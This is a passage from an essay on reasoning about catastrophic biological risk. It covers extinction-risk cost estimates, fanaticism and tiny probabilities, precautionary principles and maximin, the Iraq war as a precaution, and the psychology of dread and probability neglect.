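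To estimate the value of reducing these risks, they considered a $250 billion programme that would bring the world's health systems up to minimum standards for a century. They assumed that the programme would cut extinction risk by 1 percent and that extinction would cause the loss of 10<sup>16</sup> years of life, roughly what a population of ten billion would live over the next million years or more. They estimated that the programme would cost between 12 cents and $1,600 per life-year saved. If it were used to prevent small attacks, it would cost at least $250,000 per life-year saved.

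This argument uses probabilities throughout, but its recommendation would survive large changes in them because 10<sup>16</sup> is such a large number. At $100,000 per life-year, a common upper limit for health spending in rich countries, the programme would break even at an extinction risk of 1 in 40 million per century. If every estimate of the risk were a hundred times lower, only the lowest would fall below that threshold.

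Millett and Snyder-Beattie also discounted future benefits by 1 to 5 percent a year, so distant generations counted for very little. The programme then passed the $100,000 test only on the survey's figures, not on the other two models. They conclude that on the more conservative estimates ordinary health care is better value, though preventing extinction is still better value than preventing small attacks. Their discounted figures imply a break-even risk of roughly 1 in 5,000 per century, a probability that people can usefully dispute.

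### Thorstad's objections

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, but argues that the estimates are still badly inflated. He objects that Millett and Snyder-Beattie ignore background risk, the chance that something other than a biological weapon will end humanity. Many people who worry about extinction put the total risk at around 20 percent per century. If it stays that high, humanity can expect to last about five centuries rather than 10,000 centuries, and preventing one extinction saves far fewer lives.

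Thorstad also separates the risk in one period from the cumulative risk. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving ten million centuries, humanity would need to keep the risk in each century below about 2 in a million. People alive now may be able to reduce this century's risk, but they have much less control over the risk in the year 50,000. The last column of the table assumes that the programme reduces only this century's biological risk and that the total risk is 20 percent per century.

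| Model | Extinction risk per century | Cost per life-year, no discounting | Discounted at 1 to 5% a year | Thorstad's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50 | $0.125 to $5 | $770 to $52,000 | $250 to $10,000 |
| Laboratory research | 1.6 to 80 in a million | $31 to $1,600 | $190,000 to $16 million | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| Power law | 50 to 140 in a million | $18 to $50 | $110,000 to $500,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

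Thorstad gives $1,000 as the upper cost for the survey because his table has 0.005 where the original has 0.0005. The table above gives the corrected figure, $10,000. For comparison, he estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

With a background risk of 1 percent, the costs are about twenty times lower than in the last column, so the result depends heavily on whether the danger will last. The *time of perils* hypothesis is the view that extinction risk is high now but will soon fall permanently. *Extinction risk and longtermism* defends a related idea, that a danger such as superintelligent AI may be a single trial that humanity either survives or doesn't. Uncertainty about how long humanity will last also supports this side of the argument. If there is a 10 percent chance that humanity will last 10,000 centuries and a 90 percent chance that it will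 last five, the average is about 1,000 centuries, and the cost per life-year is only ten times the original estimate. But nearly all the value then comes from the longer future, which is given only a 10 percent chance.

Thorstad also disputes the probabilities themselves. In his 2023 post *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, he says that Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer little credible support for their estimates, and that even these are far below those of some prominent writers. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an engineered pandemic causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 30. Thorstad points out that the Gryphon assessment never mentioned such a catastrophe and modelled no more than 80 million deaths. He also doubts that even one in 10,000 repetitions of Covid-19 would end civilisation. A reader replied that the right comparison is with 10,000 different pandemics, some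 far deadlier than Covid-19, and that the amateur biology of 2085 may be much more dangerous than today's.

These replies show that the risk could be higher than past experience suggests, but they do not justify an estimate of 1 in 30. Millett and Snyder-Beattie give a better argument for taking uncertainty seriously. Suppose a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is wrong and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Doubt about a very low estimate tends to raise it, because the true risk can be far above the estimate but only slightly below it. The size of the increase depends on how plausible the higher figure is, and Thorstad is right to ask for evidence that it is plausible.

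### When any probability is enough

As the possible loss grows, the break-even probability falls. Suppose a $1 billion project would remove one possible cause of extinction. If 10<sup>16</sup> life-years are at stake and each is valued at $100,000, the project would break even if that cause had a one in a trillion chance of leading to extinction. Counting more future people lowers the threshold further, and if the loss is infinite, any probability above zero is enough, so expected-value reasoning leads to the same conclusion as possibility-based reasoning.

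In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a fantastic reward in return. If Pascal thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the mugger is telling the truth, handing over the wallet has positive expected value as long as the promised reward is more than a trillion times as valuable as the wallet. Most people conclude that Pascal should keep his wallet, but it is hard to say which step of the reasoning is wrong.

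Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that it may not be a mistake to let a tiny probability of an enormous outcome decide a choice. *Fanaticism* is the view that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, there is some prize large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the certain benefit. Wilkinson's example is a donor who can spend $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly save a life, or on research with a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. A fanatic chooses the research. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, also states the view for disasters, where it implies that for any certain harm, a tiny chance of some large enough disaster is worse.

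Wilkinson agrees that this sounds absurd but distrusts the intuition, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are good reasons to doubt anyone who ignores a 1 percent risk, but weaker reasons to doubt people who balk at a probability of 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, where it seems healthy to suspect that something has gone wrong.

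Another objection, from the philosopher Bradley Monton, is that maximising expected value works well over many repetitions, but people live only once. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so their results can average out. With a probability of 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, they would average out only if infinitely many people made such decisions, which Wilkinson thinks is plausible.

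### The devil's offers

The best argument for fanaticism is that its alternatives are also unattractive. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9 percent chance of working, then for one that gives a hundred years at 99.8 percent, and so on. Each exchange looks like a good deal because it multiplies the prize by ten and the chance of getting it by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the chance that the ticket works is below 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>, and the person dies that night.

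Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must accept one of three unpleasant results when comparing a series of tickets, each offering a larger prize than the one before at a slightly lower probability. A *reckless* theory accepts every exchange in the series. A *timid* theory refuses an exchange somewhere, however large the prize offered for a minute loss of probability. A third kind of theory holds that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which gives up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

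A timid theory may also have to reject a change that nearly everyone would call an improvement. Suppose a rescue has a 1 in 10 chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone changes it so that in 99 percent of the cases where it would have worked, it saves ten times as many people, and in the other 1 percent it saves 999. After 1,000 such changes, each saving one fewer person in that same 1 percent of cases, the rescue saves nobody in those cases and an unimaginable number of people in the other 99 percent. A timid theory may have to say that this final version is no better than the original, and so reject one of the changes that led to it.

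One natural timid view puts an upper limit on value. The worth of saving lives on Earth could then depend on how much good had already happened in distant galaxies, since the universe might be close to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas find this hard to believe. They are even more sceptical of a limit on how bad things can get, because an extra year of suffering does not seem to matter less when there have already been many.

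### Ignoring very small probabilities

Monton and the philosopher Nicholas Smith have defended a simpler response, which is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. This deals with the mugger and fits how sensible people behave. Nobody can track every remote possibility, and many support opposite actions, as in the symmetry objection to the one percent doctrine.

Whether a risk falls below a cutoff for being ignored depends on how finely one describes it. Suppose a government ignores any risk below 1 in 10,000 a year, and its analysts list fifty different attacks, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance of happening in a year. It would ignore all fifty, although the chance that at least one happens in a given year is about 1 in 1,000. The result also depends on the period chosen, since a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year is below the cutoff but amounts to about 1 in 200 over a century.

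Beckstead and Thomas describe an improved rule, *tail discounting*, which uses the total chance of an outcome at least as extreme as the one in question. If the fifty attacks were equally bad, the rule would count them together. It still has a sharp cutoff, like the one percent doctrine in reverse. However many people a disaster would kill, it counts in full if that total chance is just above the threshold but only breaks ties if the chance is just below.

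### The dismal theorem

Economists met a similar problem when studying climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) showed that under certain assumptions the expected loss from a catastrophe has no upper limit, a result he called the *dismal theorem*.

If economists have to estimate from limited data how widely future living standards could vary, their estimate will be uncertain. When they allow for that uncertainty, extreme outcomes become more likely than a bell curve would suggest, and the probabilities fall only slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

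The next assumption is that an extra dollar becomes more valuable to people, without limit, as they get poorer. In a common version, cutting everyone's consumption to a tenth makes an extra dollar a hundred times as valuable.

If the chance of consumption falling to a tenth is 1 in 1,000, to a hundredth 1 in 16,000, and to a thousandth 1 in 81,000, and a dollar in those worlds is worth 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 times its present value, then multiplying each chance by the corresponding value gives 0.1, 0.6 and 12. These products keep growing as the outcomes get worse, and their sum is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost everything today to have slightly more in the worst future. Weitzman did not recommend this. He limited how bad the worst outcome could be, and found that the answer then depended heavily on the limit.

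William Nordhaus (2009) replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the result holds only under special conditions, in which the tail is heavy enough and the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the sum can be finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again. Nordhaus also found the second condition hard to reconcile with how societies behave, since they accept many tiny risks of disaster rather than spend everything they have to remove them.

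Both men have a point about biological weapons. An attack can't kill more people than are alive, so the expected deaths are finite even if the power law is right. But the table of attacks showed that the average still depends heavily on the maximum possible toll, and counting future generations raises that maximum from billions of lives to 10<sup>16</sup> life-years.

### Is one in a thousand a tiny probability?

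Many estimates of the risk of a catastrophic biological attack or accident are around 1 in 1,000 a year, or about 10 percent over a century. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range for a pandemic caused by laboratory research, 0.016 to 0.8 percent, includes the yearly figure. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon, whom Wilkinson mentions among those willing to ignore small probabilities, set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, and Monton's threshold is many billions of times lower. The devil's last ticket had a chance below 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>.

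Policymakers can therefore decide whether to buy vaccines without settling the dispute about fanaticism. The chance that a particular programme prevents an attack is smaller than the chance of an attack, but usually not small enough for that dispute to matter. If the programme cut a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 by 1 percent, it would have a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of preventing the attack. People wear seat belts on short journeys at similar odds. But such estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten, which is enough to reverse the decision about the $700 million reserve.

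The puzzles become relevant when someone moves from the risk of a deadly epidemic to the risk of human extinction. In Millett and Snyder-Beattie's second model, a pandemic risk of 1 in 1,000 a year becomes an extinction risk of 1 in 10 million a year, because they assume that 1 in 10,000 pandemics would kill everyone or permanently destroy civilisation. An advocate who quotes the pandemic risk but justifies the budget with 10<sup>16</sup> future life-years is relying on the extinction risk, and so has to defend the 1 in 10,000 assumption too.

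## Precautionary principles and the maximin rule

Nobody knows how likely a pandemic is to end civilisation, and an official may reasonably hesitate to base a budget on a guess. Precautionary principles and the maximin rule are ways of deciding what to do about serious harm without knowing its probability. Regulators mostly use precautionary principles for pollution, food and new technology, but since 2001 governments and scholars have applied the same reasoning to terrorism.

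### Weak and strong versions

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains the appeal of precaution with cases such as asbestos. Regulators often disregarded a danger because scientists had not proved it, and the proof came too late to prevent severe damage.

The weak precautionary principle holds that uncertainty does not justify inaction. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that when the environment faces serious or irreversible damage, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds versions like this quite sensible. They reject the argument that nobody should act before there is proof, but leave open how much to do. Someone who calculates expected value can accept the Rio wording without changing the calculation.

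The strong precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof to anyone who wants to do something that might be dangerous. Under this principle, the government should stop them until they show that it is safe. The Wingspread statement of 1998 shifts the burden this way. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Precautionary principle*, the Wingspread statement and the Rio Declaration are the two most influential formulations of the precautionary principle.

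The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that each of these versions has a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. If an activity meets both conditions, the remedy applies. The table adds the one percent doctrine and a version Manson called the catastrophe principle.

| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible damage | Scientists are not yet certain | Take cost-effective measures |
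| Strong principle | Harm to health or the environment | Nobody has shown that the activity is safe | Restrict or ban it |
| One percent doctrine | Terrorists get a weapon of mass destruction | The chance is at least 1 percent | Respond as if it were certain |
| Catastrophe principle | Catastrophe | It is possible | Prevent the activity, whatever its probability of causing harm |

The catastrophe principle is purely possibility-based reasoning. Manson rejected it because the remedy might also lead to catastrophe, which is the symmetry objection. The table also shows why arguing about "precaution" in general settles nothing. Cheney's refusal to wait for a preponderance of evidence fits the Rio wording fairly well, but his remedy is far more drastic than Rio's.

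### Three rules for one vaccine

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A related rule, *minimax regret*, is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is how far its outcome falls short of the best outcome any option would have produced in the same circumstances. Neither rule uses probabilities.

Suppose a government has to decide whom to vaccinate against smallpox before any attack. The vaccine kills a few of the people who receive it.

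| Policy | Deaths without an attack | Deaths with an attack | Largest regret | Expected deaths if the chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 3,000 | 2,100 | 3 |
| Vaccinate health workers | 25 | 1,200 | 300 | 26 |
| Vaccinate everyone | 500 | 900 | 500 | 500 |

Each rule leads to a different policy. An official who minimises expected deaths waits. Under maximin, the government vaccinates everyone, because that policy's worst outcome, 900 deaths, is the least bad of the three. Under minimax regret, it vaccinates health workers, which leads to 300 more deaths than the best policy would if an attack comes, and 25 more if none comes.

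That official would switch to vaccinating health workers if the chance of an attack rose above about 1.4 percent, and to vaccinating everyone only above about 61 percent. For officials who follow either of the other two rules, the choice would not depend on the probability. An official who follows maximin would accept 500 deaths to guard against an attack with a one in a billion chance.

Minimax regret has an odd defect, though it looks like a sensible compromise here: adding a policy that the rule rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose an adviser proposes vaccinating everyone and also closing the borders, which would bring the toll to 600 without an attack and 650 with one. The largest regret is now 550 (1,200 minus 650) for vaccinating only health workers, still 500 for vaccinating everyone, and 600 for the new policy, so the rule now favours vaccinating everyone.

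### A job in Chicago

The economist John Harsanyi wrote in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that maximin was the prevailing rule for decisions under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s. He was arguing against the philosopher John Rawls, who had used the rule to derive principles of justice.

Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One job is tedious and badly paid but close to home, and the other is excellent but requires a flight to Chicago. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, so anyone who follows maximin has to stay, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. Such a person could never cross a street or drive over a bridge either. Harsanyi thinks it is extremely irrational to let one possible misfortune settle a decision "regardless of how little probability"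 one assigns to it. He grants that following maximin is sometimes reasonable, but only where maximising expected value would work about as well.

The Chicago example is a very good argument against using maximin for everything. Its bearing on cases where nobody has a usable probability is less clear, since the New Yorker can look up airlines' crash records. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for focusing on the worst case. One is that people who cannot assign sharp probabilities should decide pessimistically, and the other is that worse scenarios deserve more attention. The Chicago example counts heavily against giving the worst scenario all the attention, but it does little to weaken the argument from missing probabilities.

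Many economists deny that probabilities are ever missing in this sense. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because we can infer one from their choices. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, replies that one could infer such probabilities from the behaviour of his two Labradors, but that this would not show that the dogs had a good basis for them. Similarly, if someone bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of blue and green balls in unknown proportions, we learn nothing from the bet about what the urn contains. Kaplan and Garrick's coupons also give a stated belief a clear meaning without making it well founded.

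### Gardiner's conditions

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered objections like Harsanyi's by restricting the maximin rule. Following Rawls, he defends it only where people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, and would face outcomes they can hardly accept if they chose otherwise.

In an example that Sunstein quotes, option A leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should take B, since an extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot. The Chicago job fails two of Gardiner's conditions, because the New Yorker knows that flying is safe and cares a great deal about the better job. Gardiner also requires the feared outcome to be realistic, so that people don't take precautions against every disaster someone can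 imagine.

Bioterrorism only partly meets the condition that reliable probabilities are unavailable. Lugar's experts gave answers from 0 to 89 percent for the same five years, but a wide spread of opinion is not total ignorance, and the years without a major attack have made the highest answers untenable. Sunstein calls this *bounded uncertainty*, where people know roughly the range but nothing about where in it the truth lies. Knowing the range is often enough to choose a policy. If everyone agrees that the chance of attack in the vaccine example is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, waiting minimises expected deaths throughout the range, so maximin is unnecessary. An engineered pathogen meets the condition better, because past outbreaks provide less information about it.

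Precautions differ in how much people must give up for them. Watching hospital records for unusual clusters of illness costs little and helps in an ordinary influenza season. Bozzette and colleagues estimate that vaccinating the American public against smallpox would kill 482 people, and nobody could say that those who chose it "cared little" for what they gave up. American biodefence generally falls between the two. Spending averaged $5.4 billion a year from 2002 to 2005, according to *United States Biodefense, International Law, and the Problem of Intent*. The country could afford that, but the money could also have bought a lot of ordinary medical care.

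A contagious attack that killed hundreds of thousands of people would plainly be unacceptable. A repeat of the anthrax letters would be a serious crime, but it would hardly justify abandoning every comparison of costs. The condition also applies to the precaution. If mass vaccination or a war could go disastrously wrong, both options have outcomes one can hardly accept, and the choice is no longer between a disastrous worst case and a mild one.

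The demand for realism is the hardest to apply. If Leitenberg was right about what terrorists could do at the time, many official exercises fail Gardiner's test. But Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has made a judgment about its probability. Officials can therefore use Gardiner's rule only if they know enough to say that the chance of an attack is not trivial, but too little to give even a rough range for it. This will be true of few threats that analysts have studied for twenty years.

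Other critics object to the whole project of reducing precaution to a decision rule. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule can capture precaution and proposes a handful of practices from navigation that together match people's intuitions better. The philosopher Martin Peterson produced results meant to show that precautionary rules conflict with other reasonable demands on rational choice. Defenders answered that the precautionary principle was made for deep uncertainty, which the results did not cover. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends the results to those cases.

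Sunstein worries that Gardiner's rule may be trivial. If people can remove an unknown chance of catastrophe for a dollar, of course they should pay it. But the precautions governments argue about are expensive, and for those the condition that people care little for potential gains usually fails. Gardiner applied the rule to genetically modified crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster had applied similar reasoning to nuclear power. Sunstein warns that both examples now "look badly out of date".

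### Sunstein on catastrophic harm

Sunstein had earlier defended a precautionary principle for disasters. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. For catastrophes, he argues for extra precautions against the worst case. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, which names terrorism among its applications, bases this on three claims:

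- People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss is.
- Politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits come much later.
- Sometimes there are no probabilities to work with.

The claims about human error and political delay are reasons to calculate expected value properly, and only Sunstein's last claim goes beyond expected value. His later essay *Maximin* (2020) has a similar split. It concludes that the maximin rule is generally a bad idea for regulators because it is likely to make people worse off, but it allows four exceptions. Two are cases where the worst outcome is fairly probable, or improbable but enormous, and there ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend the same precautions. The other two are cases where no probabilities are available and cases with fat tails.

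By 2024 Sunstein had reduced the decision whether to use maximin to two questions, which were how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes and what people would lose by following the rule. Suppose a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. Maximin supports a ban, to avoid a loss that would be very small for a government. If the possible loss were thousands of lives and the possible gain slight, a ban would be much more attractive. Sunstein's approach is a rough cost-benefit comparison without probabilities, and it works only if people can say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another.

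It also has to include what Sunstein calls miracles, which are small or unknown chances of an extraordinary benefit. He doubts that anyone can soundly estimate the probability of horrific harm from artificial intelligence in the next fifty years, but he also expects that a policy eliminating its worst cases would sacrifice great gains in health and safety. Research on dangerous microbes raises the same difficulty, since the same work could lead to a disaster or to a vaccine that prevents one.

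### Steel's two requirements

Another way to repair the principle is to keep it general but restrict how people use it. The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that precautions should be proportional to the threat, with stronger measures for more plausible and more severe threats. He breaks proportionality into two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against that precaution. *Efficiency* means that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

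A ministry might want to close a laboratory because an accident there could start an epidemic. But the closure could leave the country without a treatment when an epidemic comes from elsewhere. If a possible epidemic is reason enough to forbid something, it is reason to forbid both the research and the closure, so the ministry's principle fails the consistency test. The principle would pass if it required more evidence, such as a record of accidents at similar laboratories or a specific disease that the research is likely to help treat. The evidence may then support only one side.

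Requiring consistency thus turns the symmetry objection into a usable test. Applying it still takes judgment, because the word "plausible" largely takes the place of a probability. But the test stops officials from demanding proof of safety from opponents while requiring none for their own plan. Officials applied roughly this double standard before the invasion of Iraq.

### The Iraq war as a precaution

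*Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006), by the terrorism scholar Jessica Stern and the law professor Jonathan Wiener, argues in detail that the American security strategy of September 2002 applied the precautionary principle to terrorists and hostile states. The strategy called for action "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". American and British leaders argued that Saddam Hussein had to show that Iraq had no forbidden weapons, just as a strong precautionary rule requires a chemical company to show that its product is safe. Iraq could hardly have done so, because disclosing weapons would have raised suspicions of more, and officials treated denials as stonewalling.

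In the London Review of Books (2004), David Runciman likewise described Tony Blair's case for the Iraq war in terms of precaution. The usual supporters and opponents of precaution had switched sides. Bush had rejected the Kyoto climate treaty partly because the science was incomplete, while European Greens who favoured precaution about food and the environment asked for firm findings about Iraq. The economist Olivier Godard objected that more sophisticated versions of the principle, such as the European Commission's, require scientific assessment, proportionality and a comparison of costs and benefits. Stern and Wiener accept that the war did not fit these versions but say it fitted the more aggressive ones.

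They do not think weak evidence alone made the war wrong. A 1 percent yearly chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people amounts to 5,000 expected deaths a year, and they would add something for the special horror of losing so many people at once. Reducing such a risk could justify a costly measure. But even certainty that Iraq had the weapons would not have been enough to justify the war, which might still have done more harm than it prevented. The public argument about whether the weapons were "real" left out this comparison of harms.

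Stern and Wiener compare the reduction in the target risk, plus any side benefits, with the costs and the *countervailing risks*, the new dangers the precaution creates. Forecasters badly underestimated the costs of the war. One group of economists had expected it to cost $125 billion, with about 35,000 lives lost, over thirty years. A later study put the figures at $268 billion and 32,000 lives after less than three years.

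Invading Iraq brought new dangers, including fresh recruits for al-Qaeda and the loss of troops who might have been needed elsewhere. The most awkward was that the invasion could scatter the weapons it was meant to seize. Thieves did take 380 tons of high explosives that international inspectors had sealed and had warned the Americans to guard. Stern and Wiener observe that this danger would have been greater if Iraq had possessed the weapons that Bush and Blair cited to justify the invasion.

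This is easier to see in hindsight, and intelligence agencies had reasons to fear the opposite mistake of underestimating a weapons programme. Stern and Wiener list eleven occasions since 1949 when a country's programme turned out to be more advanced than analysts had thought. They want the White House to review counterterrorism measures before adopting them, as it already does with environmental regulations. Advocates of early action would complain that a review causes delay, but the months of diplomacy before the war left plenty of time for one.

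### When biodefence adds to the danger

Countervailing risks are particularly hard to avoid in research on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 restricted offensive work but allowed defensive research, which Malet (2012) notes involved experiments with the same pathogens. Governments could not easily tell whether a rival was working on defence or preparing an attack, and they intensified their own work in response. Klotz and Sylvester, writing about the American programme after 2001, think the race to develop countermeasures may have made a bioterrorist attack more likely and international cooperation harder.

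This claim depends on how likely each person given access to dangerous agents is to cause an outbreak, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that outsiders carry out a contagious attack that would kill 500,000 people, and that a research programme would produce a treatment that cuts the toll to 400,000. The programme then saves an average of 100 lives a year, but it also gives 1,000 more people access to dangerous agents. If each has a one in a million chance per year of causing, by malice or by accident, an outbreak that kills 400,000 people despite the treatment, the programme adds about 400 expected deaths a year, four times as many as it prevents. If each person's chance is one in ten million, the programme adds about 40 and saves lives overall. The break-even chance is one in four million.

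Nobody can measure a rate that low directly, and the anthrax letters are evidence only that it is above zero. Klotz and Sylvester's conclusion is reasonable but unproven. Still, their calculation shows which facts would matter, such as how many people gain access, how carefully laboratories screen and supervise them, and how much the treatment would help.

Maximin compares only the worst outcome of each option and ignores how likely it is. Without the programme the worst outcome is 500,000 deaths, and with it the worst is 400,000, so the rule favours the programme even if it gives access to a million people instead of a thousand. A government following the rule will not notice that a precaution has made the worst outcome more likely. If the research might create a deadlier agent, the rule makes the opposite mistake and forbids the work, however small the chance of an escape.

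Restricting access to dangerous pathogens is a precaution with its own risks. After September 11, Congress limited who could work with certain pathogens. In *Dreaded Risks and the Control of Biological Weapons*, Stern warned that doctors and scientists might become unwilling or unable to study them. If fewer people understand a disease, a natural outbreak could do more damage.

Officials can avoid part of the dilemma by judging biodefence project by project. According to *United States Biodefense*, most biodefence work is clearly benign, including detectors, air filtration, disease surveillance and training for emergency workers. These measures save lives in an attack without giving many more people access to dangerous agents, so Steel's efficiency requirement favours them where they would do as much good as laboratory work. "Threat assessment" projects are less credibly defensive, according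 to the same source. Before pursuing them, a government should have to estimate the danger they would add as well as the threat they are meant to address.

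## Dread and probability neglect

Officials who weigh a threat against the danger of defending against it still answer to voters, who may fear a biological attack more than an ordinary epidemic with a much higher expected toll. Psychologists have two main explanations for such fears. One is that people judge hazards largely by qualities other than expected deaths, and are most afraid of *dread risks*, which seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary. The other is *probability neglect*, in which people react to how bad an outcome is and give little weight to how likely it is. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, argues that terrorists have a working knowledge of probability neglect and can use it to create far more fear than the expected harm justifies.

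### Two dimensions of perceived risk

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked groups of Americans, including students and members of the League of Women Voters, to judge how risky thirty hazards were. They also had people rate hazards on qualities such as whether those exposed had chosen the risk, whether they could control it, how new it was, and whether it could kill many people at once.

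Many of these qualities go together. People who call a hazard uncontrollable usually call it catastrophic too, so researchers can combine the two ratings without losing much information. Slovic's group did this with factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces many ratings to a few scores. The two main scores were dread and unfamiliarity. Hazards score high on unfamiliarity if they are new, invisible, slow to show their effects or poorly understood. A survey in 1978 and 1979 supplied more than 50,000 ratings, and a repeat in 1987 gave similar results. Slovic reviewed this research in *Perception of risk* (1987).

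Nuclear power was rated at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but participants saw them as familiar, voluntary and much less dreadful, and judged them less risky. Across the thirty hazards, ratings of dread and of how likely a mishap was to be fatal predicted the groups' judgments of risk almost perfectly. This result is for group averages, and individuals vary much more. The same people gave both sets of ratings, so ratings of dread and risk may partly measure the same feeling.

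The thirty hazards included vaccinations and antibiotics but not biological weapons, whose position we have to infer. An engineered virus would probably score very high on both dimensions, since its victims could not see it, choose whether to be exposed or easily escape it, and even doctors might not recognise the disease. Seasonal influenza kills people every year but is far more familiar. Neither score depends on how often a hazard kills. In 2007 AIDS killed about 2 million people, avian influenza killed 59, and biological terrorism killed nobody.

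### Electric shocks and a film star's kiss

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, tested whether probability matters less when an outcome arouses strong feelings. They asked some people how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical experiment with some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. They asked others the same question about a $20 penalty. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, gives the median answers. For the penalty, they were $1 at a 1 percent chance and $18 at a 99 percent chance. For the shock, they were $7 at 1 percent and $10 at 99 percent.

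On a simple expected-value calculation, someone who would pay $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance of a shock should pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1 percent chance. The median answer was $7, or 70 times as much. People also overpaid to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20, an expected loss of only 20 cents, but by much less.

Rottenstreich and Hsee found a similar pattern for pleasant outcomes. They offered 40 people an imaginary choice between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. The share who chose the kiss was 35 percent when the prize was certain and 70 percent when the chance of getting it was 1 percent.

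This second result did not replicate when Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the kiss study with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*. The kiss was chosen by 47 percent of people when the chance of getting it was 1 percent and by 51 percent when it was certain, a very small difference in the opposite direction from the original. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists this as the only recorded attempt to repeat the work and classes it as a failure.

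Klein's group did not repeat the shock study, which is more relevant to fear. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) report running a revised version and finding no significant difference between the sums people named for a 1 percent chance of a shock and for a certain shock. This supports the original finding, but Zeckhauser and Sunstein already believed in the effect, and a small study can easily miss a real difference.

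### Ignoring a probability or struggling to use it

*The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) reports a better experiment, which compared Basel students' choices about frightening outcomes with the same students' choices about money. Each student first said how much extra they would pay for a drug without a particular side effect, such as insomnia or memory loss. They then chose between pairs of drugs that might cause side effects, and between pairs of gambles in which they might lose the sums they had just named.

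Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. Drug A has a 15 percent chance of causing fever, and drug B has a 10 percent chance of causing insomnia. The expected losses are 3 francs for A and 2.50 for B, so a student who considers probability should choose B. Under the maximin rule, which psychologists call minimax when they apply it to losses, the student compares only the worst outcome of each drug and should choose A, because fever is less bad than insomnia.

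In the first study, the rule that ignores probability best described the choices of 5 percent of the 40 students when the outcomes were money and 45 percent when they were drug side effects. In a later study of 96 students, the figures were 21 and 76 percent. Students in that study had to open boxes on a screen to see the outcomes and probabilities. On average, they looked at a probability 5.5 times per choice about money and 4 times per choice about drugs.

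So the students did not completely ignore the probabilities of side effects, even if many chose as though they had. Pachur and colleagues also found that a more complicated theory, in which people distort probabilities but still use them, fitted the drug choices about as well.

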